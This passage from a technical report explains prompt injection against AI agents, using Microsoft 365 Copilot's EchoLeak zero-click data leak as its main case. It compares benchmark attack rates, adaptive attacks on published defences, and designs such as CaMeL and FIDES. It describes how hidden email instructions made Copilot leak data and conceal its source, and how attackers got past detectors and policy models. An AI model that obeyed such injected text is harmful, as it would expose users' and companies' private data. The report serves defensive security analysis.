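Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click, because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not list it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the leak would have looked like a broken image to the employee. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and the documents and messages that Copilot had retrieved.

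Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. In its notice of 11 June, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 in severity (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that it was publishing the notice only for transparency (heise online, *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*). Ravia knows of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack.

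Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot in some contexts. These changes close particular routes, and researchers soon found another, which they demonstrated in June 2026. The victim clicks a link whose address contains the attacker's text. Copilot may take that text as an instruction, search the victim's data and put the results into outgoing requests, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its servers, and there were no reports of real attacks.

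Ravia calls this pattern an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The classical comparison is a setuid program, which runs on Unix with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. A user with few rights can sometimes get such a program to open files for them. Copilot was likewise a confused deputy, since it used the employee's right to read documents on behalf of a stranger.

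Microsoft and the US vulnerability database disagreed on whether the attack crossed a security boundary, which is partly why the database rated it only 7.5. A stranger's email and a company's internal documents formally belong to different security domains, but nothing separates them inside the model's input.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Microsoft first filed EchoLeak under command injection, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows, and later moved it to the general injection category, which covers software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input. In SQL injection, a special element might be the quotation mark that ends a value and lets the rest of the text run as a command. The instructions in the EchoLeak email were ordinary prose, with no such element to neutralise.

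The table compares a web shop that uses a parameterised query with Copilot.

| Step | Web shop's database | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The developer writes the instruction | A command with an empty slot for the search term | A prompt in ordinary language |
| The software interprets it | The database parses the command and fixes its structure | No separate step exists |
| Outside text arrives | The search term goes into the slot | The email's tokens join the same sequence as the prompt |
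| The software acts | The database looks for a product with that name | The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence |
| The outside text contains a command | The search finds no such product | The model may carry out the command |

The database is safe because the command is fixed before the customer's text arrives. A model has no such step, because each new token depends on all the text before it, including the email. Role labels influence how the model treats that text, but they don't enforce a separation between instructions and data as the database's slots do.

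In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's NCSC, David C warns that the comparison can therefore mislead developers into expecting a similar cure. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of data leaks led to better defaults. The post warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build LLMs into most applications without planning for prompt injection, which may never be completely cured.

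David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler because its programmer knew whose authority each instruction should use. No programmer writes the step in which a model turns a paragraph into a tool call, so there is nowhere to specify whose authority applies. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

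The post also describes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule, which is close to the Biba integrity model, would have stopped EchoLeak because a stranger has no right to read the company's documents. But it would also stop Copilot from comparing a supplier's emailed offer with the internal budget, which is the kind of task people use it for.

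### Some outside instructions are legitimate

Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to decide which instructions to follow. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue in a software project. The issue's page mentions that it depends on a second issue, so the agent reads and summarises both. Text from outside has changed the agent's task in a way that helps the user. An agent also has to follow outside text when it uses a tool, because the tool's documentation explains how to use it.

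Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a program fetches new code while it is running. Web browsers do this on almost every page, and they can do it fairly safely because they know which address each script came from and run it in a sandbox with limited rights. A website also has an owner who decides which scripts belong there.

Agents lack these protections. Text in the context has no reliable mark of origin, and the closest thing to a sandbox is the model's learned tendency to give some sources less weight. Users also describe their tasks loosely and expect the agent to find the missing instructions as it works. Android discourages apps from loading code dynamically, but barring agents from following instructions they find while working would make them much less useful.

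*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks on agents, measures how much more often attacks succeed when agents have this freedom. In its simulated banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had fully specified the task and 66.7% when the user left the most to the agent. The groups were small, but the pattern was generally the same in the other simulated settings.

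### What delimiters, detectors and training achieve

The three main ways to make a model treat outside text as data are delimiters, detectors and training. Microsoft (2025) describes its delimiters and detector as probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training also gives only a statistical guarantee. A deterministic defence, by contrast, guarantees that a particular attack will fail.

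Delimiters mark the outside text. In Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything between two markers. The software can instead put a special character between the words of the outside text, or encode the text. The marking imitates the slot in a parameterised query, but it works only as long as the model treats the marked text as data.

**Detectors** are separate classifiers that screen the text, like the one the EchoLeak email got past. They can also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* tested the detector PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model that resisted more than 90% of a fixed set of attacks on its own. PIGuard reduced the success rate of those attacks to zero, but the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. Attacks generated to get around the detector still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

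**Training** teaches the model itself to ignore injected instructions, and it has made the most visible progress. Anthropic used a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan to measure how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against its own models and others. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder report the results.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
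|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios that tested the model as a browser agent.

OpenAI's result is harder to interpret. The company trained an automated attacker against models that were learning to defend themselves, then used it to harden GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red* (2026) says that this made GPT-5.6 highly robust, but GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than its predecessor on the Gray Swan benchmark. Perhaps resistance to one attacker does not fully carry over to others. OpenAI acknowledges that the attacker has had less training on images and multi-turn attacks.

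The success of an attack also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

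Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows how it copes with known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each defence, using both automated attackers and people. The original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

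| Approach | Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests that an injection should fail | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
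| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate, for example, was 2% on the same benchmark where the adaptive attack reached 96%. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. Together they succeeded on every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

These rates come from attackers who had plenty of computing power and could keep refining an attack, often with feedback such as a detector's confidence score, so they do not mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would work. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure how much effort it took. They used different benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

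Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. They also point out that testing can never prove a defence robust. At best, it shows that skilled people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

Later tests used newer models and many more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer, much as EchoLeak did. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

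Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of attacks that worked. However, they could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

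By autumn 2026 the best models had nearly saturated this kind of test, with some scoring below 1%. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a stronger automated attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They built 100 scenarios, allowed up to 320 attempts at each, and switched off the defences outside the Gemini models to measure the models themselves. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

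| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 1% | 1% |

The result depended heavily on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when one of three smaller Gemini models attacked, but it lost 13 of the 100 scenarios when another copy of Gemini 4 Argon attacked. A measured success rate can therefore become outdated when a better attacker appears, even if the defending model has not changed.

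The attacker's goal in these scenarios was a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model might refuse a harmful action for other reasons, even after accepting the injected instruction as genuine. An attacker attempting something harmful, such as theft, would therefore probably succeed less often than the attackers in these scenarios. But an attacker can also combine harmless steps to cause harm.

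### A one per cent chance, repeated

If a system relies on the model to refuse injected instructions, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a probabilistic trusted computing base and compare it to a processor that only usually refuses to run data as code. If a reference monitor lets through 1% of forbidden requests, an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

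The earlier calculation for repeated attacks on a network applies here too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

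If the model becomes ten times more reliable, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which takes little extra effort when each attempt is an email.

Cryptography can accept a small chance of failure because no realistic number of guesses is likely to find a secret key. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with a defence that an attacker can break with a cluster of processors in a day. A model's failure rate reflects only the attacks that people have tried so far, and nobody can prove that a better attack does not exist.

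The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they are not. The next table compares its predictions with measured results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, in which an adaptive attacker targeted coding agents.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
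| Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk here, most likely because some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never succeed against half of the targets and succeed 2% of the time against the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each target the attacker has succeeded against only 43% of them, not the predicted 63%, and can never exceed 50%.

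Attackers also learn from their failures, which has the opposite effect. In the DeepMind test, Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 attempts. At that pace it would have lost about 26 after 320 attempts, but it lost 34.

The formula also leaves out practice and reuse. An attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant, practise out of the victim's sight, and then send one working email to thousands of companies. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

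### Fewer attempts, less damage

A defender can limit the number of attempts, *n*. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the system blocks further attempts after five, the attacker's overall chance is about 5%. The limit has to apply per assistant or per recipient, because an attacker can send every email from a new address.

Alerts can have a similar effect. Let *q* be the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out. Each attempt then ends the contest with a success (probability *p*), ends it with a detection (probability (1 − *p*)*q*), or changes nothing, in which case the attacker tries again. The attacker's chance of winning before being caught is

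$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}$$

If *p* is 1%, an attacker who never gives up succeeds 9% of the time when the defender notices one in ten failed attempts, and 2% of the time when the defender notices half of them. Without alerts, the attacker would eventually succeed.

Failed attacks are hard to notice because usually nothing visible happens when a model ignores an injected instruction. David C recommends keeping detailed logs, possibly including the model's full input and output, and investigating failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. In EchoLeak's case, an image request that the browser blocked might have been a sign of a failed attempt. Limits and alerts don't help against an attacker who has practised elsewhere and needs only one email.

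*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Narisetty and colleagues report that OpenAI has said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If so, reducing an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% might seem pointless.

The value of a lower attack success rate depends on how much damage each success can do. Suppose a shop's support agent receives 2,000 malicious messages a year and can refund at most $50 without approval. At a success rate of 1%, the shop loses about $1,000 a year, and at 0.1% it loses about $100. The improvement is worth having, and the shop can budget for the remaining losses.

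Suppose the same agent can send the whole customer database to any address. The first successful attack does almost all of the damage. Even if each malicious message has only a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 2,000 succeeds is 86%, so the better model hardly helps.

A lower rate is therefore most useful when something else limits the damage. Microsoft designs its products so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than counting on blocking every one. For example, it blocks known routes for leaking data, and Copilot can draft an email in Outlook but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, give agents only short-lived privileges, and ask the user to confirm risky actions. Willison (2025) sees EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the trifecta's three ingredients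 would have prevented the theft.

### Verdict

EchoLeak is **newly structured**. The separation of code and data assumes that software can tell which part of its input is a command before it acts, and a language model has no step that does this. The link filter that missed a notation and the Teams service that fetched any address were ordinary flaws that Microsoft could fix in the usual way.

The classical controls that still work limit what the assistant can reach and where its output can go. They include least privilege, strict rules on outgoing links and images, and user confirmation. Designs such as CaMeL and FIDES go further by enforcing rules, outside the model, that restrict how untrusted text may influence its actions.

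These limits do not stop an injected email from distorting the answer itself. For example, Copilot might tell an employee that the attacker's account number is the supplier's, and the employee might then pay the attacker. Data can also leak through destinations that the rules allow.

The assistant's provider has to do most of the defensive work. Microsoft's customers could not have fixed EchoLeak themselves, though they can use sensitivity labels to stop Copilot from accessing some files, which reduces what an attack can expose. Model developers can continue to lower attacks' success rate, and they need to test it against attackers who adapt. Companies that build their own agents have to set the agents' privileges, limits on attempts, and alerts.

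## CaMeL and FIDES: enforcing rules outside the model

EchoLeak worked because the model that read the stranger's email also chose what to do next. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES separate these two jobs. In both designs, the model that plans the actions does not normally see untrusted text. Ordinary code checks every tool call against a policy, so the check still applies even if an attacker fools a model.

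### A plan written as code

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and proposes an extension. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts specific items from it, such as a date or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and stores the results.

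In their example, the agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him when a meeting starts.

| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| Read the messages in the channel | The interpreter, using the chat tool | Other people wrote the messages |
| Extract Bob's address from them | The quarantined model | The address came from those messages |
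| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | The interpreter, if the policy allows it | |

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to delete the channel. The quarantined model may accept the instruction, but it has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads. The plan has no deletion step, so the channel stays. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, and the plan would then send Bob's message there.

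To prevent this, CaMeL attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities were tokens that granted access to a file. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their records and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy that accepts only trusted recipients would stop the message until the user confirmed it, even if the address really is Bob's.

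The interpreter is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense. The plan also restores an assumption that agents otherwise break, because for the length of one task there is a fixed program that other software can inspect before it runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses this to check rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, which makes it hard to state a rule such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a model of all the paths it could take and checks such rules before the first tool call. If the plan would cut a computer off from the network without the required approval, CaMeLoT rejects it, and the privileged model can repair it.

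*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some Python features, such as errors that change which code runs next, make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, and it proposes a purpose-built language instead. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated an information leak in their own system in which an attacker deliberately triggers such an error.

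### Labels on every piece of data

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which a model picks one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy label lists who may read the data. When a model or a tool combines data, the result carries the union of the restrictions on its inputs. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

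$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

where the symbol ⊔, called a join, combines two labels into the least restrictive label that respects both. One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one report, and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

The rule treats everything in a model's input as a source of everything the model produces, because nobody can reliably tell which parts affected the output. On its own, the rule would leave an assistant unable to do much after reading its first email, since every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it, and the answer goes into another variable. Unlike CaMeL's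 planner, it can also open a variable and read the text, but its whole context is untrusted from then on.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision came from a trusted context, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. For messages, they suggest that the decision to send and the choice of recipient should be trusted, while the text may include untrusted material.

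The email assistant from the earlier example has to find out when a supplier wants to meet, then confirm the time. The supplier's address comes from the company's own contact list, which counts as trusted. In the first run, the assistant leaves the supplier's email in a variable, and a quarantined model extracts the proposed time. In the second run, the email contains an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. The planning model opens the email, follows the instruction and reads the contract.

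| | Allowed run | Blocked run |
|---|---|---|
| Email text in the planner's context | No | Yes |
| Requested action | Send the time to the supplier | Send the contract to an outsider |
| Decision and recipient | Trusted | Untrusted |
| People who may read the content | The user and the supplier | Only the user |
| Result | Passes both rules | Fails both rules |

The last column shows how the join combines the labels. The user and the supplier may read the email, and the user and a colleague may read the contract, so only the user may read anything derived from both. Either rule alone would have blocked the message. The labels stay with the data when a model rewords it, whereas AGATE's text matching can miss a paraphrase.

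Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains. For example, the planner may have to create a calendar entry only if an email includes a meeting request. When the quarantined model checks the email for a request, FIDES can restrict its answer to yes or no. The policy can then accept that answer even though it came from untrusted text, because one bit is too small to carry an instruction. An attacker can still make the answer wrong.

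The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Suppose an agent opens one web page if a bank balance is above a certain amount and another if it is below. Neither request contains the balance, but the pages' owner learns something about it. FIDES leaves this gap open because closing it would block most calls visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything secret.

### What they achieve on AgentDojo

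Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. The undefended agent completed 84%. They also report that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

In the FIDES tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to zero. Costa and colleagues excluded a few cases that AgentDojo miscounted, such as attacks it scored as successful although the policy had blocked them. They also marked as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses, and nobody has such a list in advance outside a benchmark.

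FIDES reduced task completion more than CaMeL did with o3. In the banking set, GPT-4o completed 98.8% of tasks undefended but 52.5% under FIDES. Many of the failures were intended, since some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes most of FIDES's developers, argues that such comparisons are unfair because real agents without these defences ask people to approve consequential actions. The team therefore counted approvals. It also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the labels and policies and can take them into account when planning. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

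| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels, but no variables | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With approvals allowed, the first three completed similar shares of tasks, so labels are a way to ask people for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels cannot replace approvals meant to catch the model's own mistakes.

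*AutoDojo* independently compares the defences, using attacks it generates against each one. The next table shows its results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a 2026 model, across 57 tasks and 389 attack cases. Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and arguments. DRIFT restricts the agent to a plan derived from the request, and ROPE requires sensitive arguments to trace back to the user.

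| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 16.5% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| ROPE | 73.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the most secure defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five main models. The reduction was much larger than the seven-point loss in the original results, probably in part because the planning models differed. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, for example, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1, which handled variables better. The studies also differ in implementation and policies, so neither study's loss should be taken as a property of the design itself.

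CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) compared several defences in one AgentDojo set-up and found CaMeL significantly slower than those that only change the prompt or filter text, because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool calls.

### Do the rules hold when attackers adapt?

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also looked strong until attackers adapted to them. In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed sets of attacks. They then tested Progent against adaptive attacks.

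Progent's checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the policy and can update it as the task proceeds. The attack tried to make that model expand the policy to permit a malicious action, using injected text that presented the action as a harmless step the user had already authorised. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, working on AgentDojo's banking, messaging and office tasks. The researchers repeated the study three times.

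| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because its gentler wording, meant for the policy model, also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The test covered one defence and one handwritten attack. No attack in the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, so the averages depend on the other two sets.

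*AutoDojo* adds broader evidence, although its attacker sees only which injections succeed and gets six rounds to improve them. Its attacks more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which relies on a model to judge instructions while it runs. Against CaMeL, no attack succeeded in the banking or messaging tasks on any of the five models, but up to about 5% succeeded in the travel tasks. Those successes may come from an AgentDojo travel attack that aims only to change the words of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

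Both studies therefore support the view that a fixed check is harder to get around than a detector. Narisetty and colleagues note that an attack that reaches its goal using only actions the policy permits has yet to be tried.

### Two zeros that mean different things

A defence can stop every attack in a test because it makes success impossible, or because the model happened to behave well. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) rates 22 agent defences by the source of their guarantee. The lowest level relies on a model's own judgment, as with a warning in the prompt. Above that are fixed rules such as keyword lists, then recorded facts such as a real confirmation by the user. CaMeL, FIDES and sandboxes rank higher still, because software can decide every possible case of a question such as whether labelled data may reach a tool. Two raters agreed on 20 of the 22 ratings, but both were language models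 of the same family, so this shows only that the scheme can be applied consistently.

Yin then compared two pairs of defences on an agent that ran DeepSeek's chat model. One pair combined a warning in the prompt with a keyword filter. The other allowed risky actions only after the platform had recorded a confirmation, and limited what each action could touch. Neither pair let through any of 360 attacks.

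The first pair also completed none of 20 harmless tasks, while the second completed all of them. When attackers knew the defences, the model behind the second pair attempted the malicious action in 57% of cases, and the gate blocked every attempt. The first pair's zero attack success rate depended on the model, which sometimes named the harmful tool but left out the details needed to run it. A different model might include them.

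When Yin moved both pairs to AgentDojo's banking tasks, 1.9% of attacks got past the first pair and 0.5% past the second, compared with 4.3% for an undefended agent. The second pair's three failures were all password changes. Its gate only compared recipients with an approved list, so its guarantee by construction did not cover password changes, which have no recipient.

An approved list also can't separate legitimate payments from attacks when both go to the same account. In one banking task, the user asks to pay a new landlord whose account number the attackers also use. Including that number on the list lets the attacks through, and omitting it blocks the rent payment. In AgentDojo's other three settings, where legitimate recipients vary more, the second pair gave no significant improvement over an undefended agent. Yin did not run CaMeL or FIDES, so the experiment tests only the reasoning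 behind their rating.

### Who writes the policy?

CaMeL and FIDES could use sensible rules for AgentDojo because its tools and tasks were known in advance. A real user describes the task in ordinary language, and least privilege would require a new policy for each task.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the problem with GitLab, a site where developers store code and discuss issues. A user tells a browser agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The narrowest policy that permits this would let the agent go to issue 745 and write in its comment box, and block everything else in GitLab and the user's browser session.

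Then the user asks the agent to summarise issue 745. The agent needs permission to read the issue but not to comment. If the system adds the new permission to the old ones, the agent reads text that strangers wrote while it can still post in the user's name, so a prompt injection could make it post. Resetting the agent's context and predicting a new policy is secure, but the agent then loses the conversation so far. If the system keeps the context, untrusted text in it may influence which new permissions the system predicts.

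FIDES would help with part of this, because the agent could post the comment without opening the issue's text, and a quarantined model could write the summary. But integrity labels do not represent which issue the user meant. If the planning model misread the issue number, the comment would go to the wrong issue, and FIDES would still treat the decision as trusted.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that for a translation to be correct, the formal policy and the user's words must agree on every authorization decision in every state the system can reach. No program can check this exactly, because natural language is ambiguous. For example, an instruction not to share sensitive data doesn't specify which data is sensitive. The paper suggests working towards a weaker standard by first fixing the meaning of such terms, limiting how people can phrase policies, and bounding the remaining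 error. Current systems that translate requests into policies mostly rely on a language model whose output nobody verifies. Narisetty and colleagues attacked this component in Progent.

Someone also has to assign the labels, deciding which email headers, files and database fields are trustworthy. In the deployed form of FIDES, a missing label defaults to trusted, according to Narisetty and colleagues. When a user pastes in a stranger's text, it also gets the same trust as a request the user typed.

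### Clicks that carry no meaning

CaMeL and FIDES work best when each tool has a clear purpose, such as sending a message to a named person. A browser agent has only low-level actions such as clicks and keystrokes. The same kind of click can approve a payment or close a pop-up, so a policy about clicks is either too strict or too loose.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that enforces policies on the requests an agent's browser sends to websites. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser must send a request before anything changes on the site, and that request shows what the click does. ceLLMate needs information from the website's developers to do this, and software still has to derive the policy from the user's words.

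Kolluri and colleagues used blunter rules for WASP, the benchmark that simulates GitLab and Reddit. They treated nearly every click and keystroke as consequential and hid all text written by other users. PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without any approvals and completed 50% to 85% of the tasks, depending on the site and the model. However, the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent can do without reading the hidden text.

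A command shell poses a similar difficulty because this one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a shell and tested them with five models. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which task completion was measured. Of the defences added in that test, only Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, measurably improved security. The adaptations may have been poor versions of the originals, but the results suggest that the protection does not transfer easily to agents with general-purpose tools.

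### Labels that spread, and exceptions to them

The propagation rule only adds restrictions. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize ten emails from ten people and send the summary to a manager. Only the user and the sender may read each email, so only the user may read a summary of all ten. The strict secrecy rule therefore blocks the message. After a long session, almost everything is untrusted and almost nobody may read it. Security researchers call this label explosion.

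Variables only delay the problem, so researchers are trying to make the labels more precise. One method identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone, so that the new answer carries fewer restrictions. Others would estimate how much each input affected the output, for instance by removing the input and seeing what changes. These methods replace a label that is certain but overly cautious with an estimate. It is unclear how finely to label, because a model processes its whole context as one stream of tokens.

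The older solution is a controlled exception, called declassification when it releases secret data and endorsement when it accepts untrusted data. For example, FIDES can allow the summary for the manager because the user asked for it and no untrusted text influenced the decision.

In PRUDENTIA, the agent can ask the user to endorse a document before reading it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but one careless click then approves all ten, including any that an attacker added. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether someone may see private data depends too much on the situation. They prefer to ask the user about each message that would share such data.

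### Data that misleads without giving orders

Outside text could mislead a model even if the model never followed instructions in it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description contains faulty usage examples. An agent that copies them makes the wrong calls, although nobody told it to. Separating instructions from data cannot remove this risk, because an agent that acts on data will always reflect that data in its actions.

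The rules do not stop every attack on the email assistant. In the allowed run, an attacker who had taken over the supplier's mailbox could propose a false meeting time, and the assistant would confirm it. Every check would pass, because the user did ask to confirm the supplier's time. An attacker's email might also cause the quarantined model to write an empty or slanted summary. A stricter policy could require the content of messages to be trusted too, but then the assistant could not pass on anything it learned from an email. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that only change the text a user reads.

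### Combining the two kinds of defence

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows the trade-off on newly generated attack cases, probably about 40, since the percentages move in steps of 2.5 points. PromptArmor is a filter that cleans outside text before the agent reads it.

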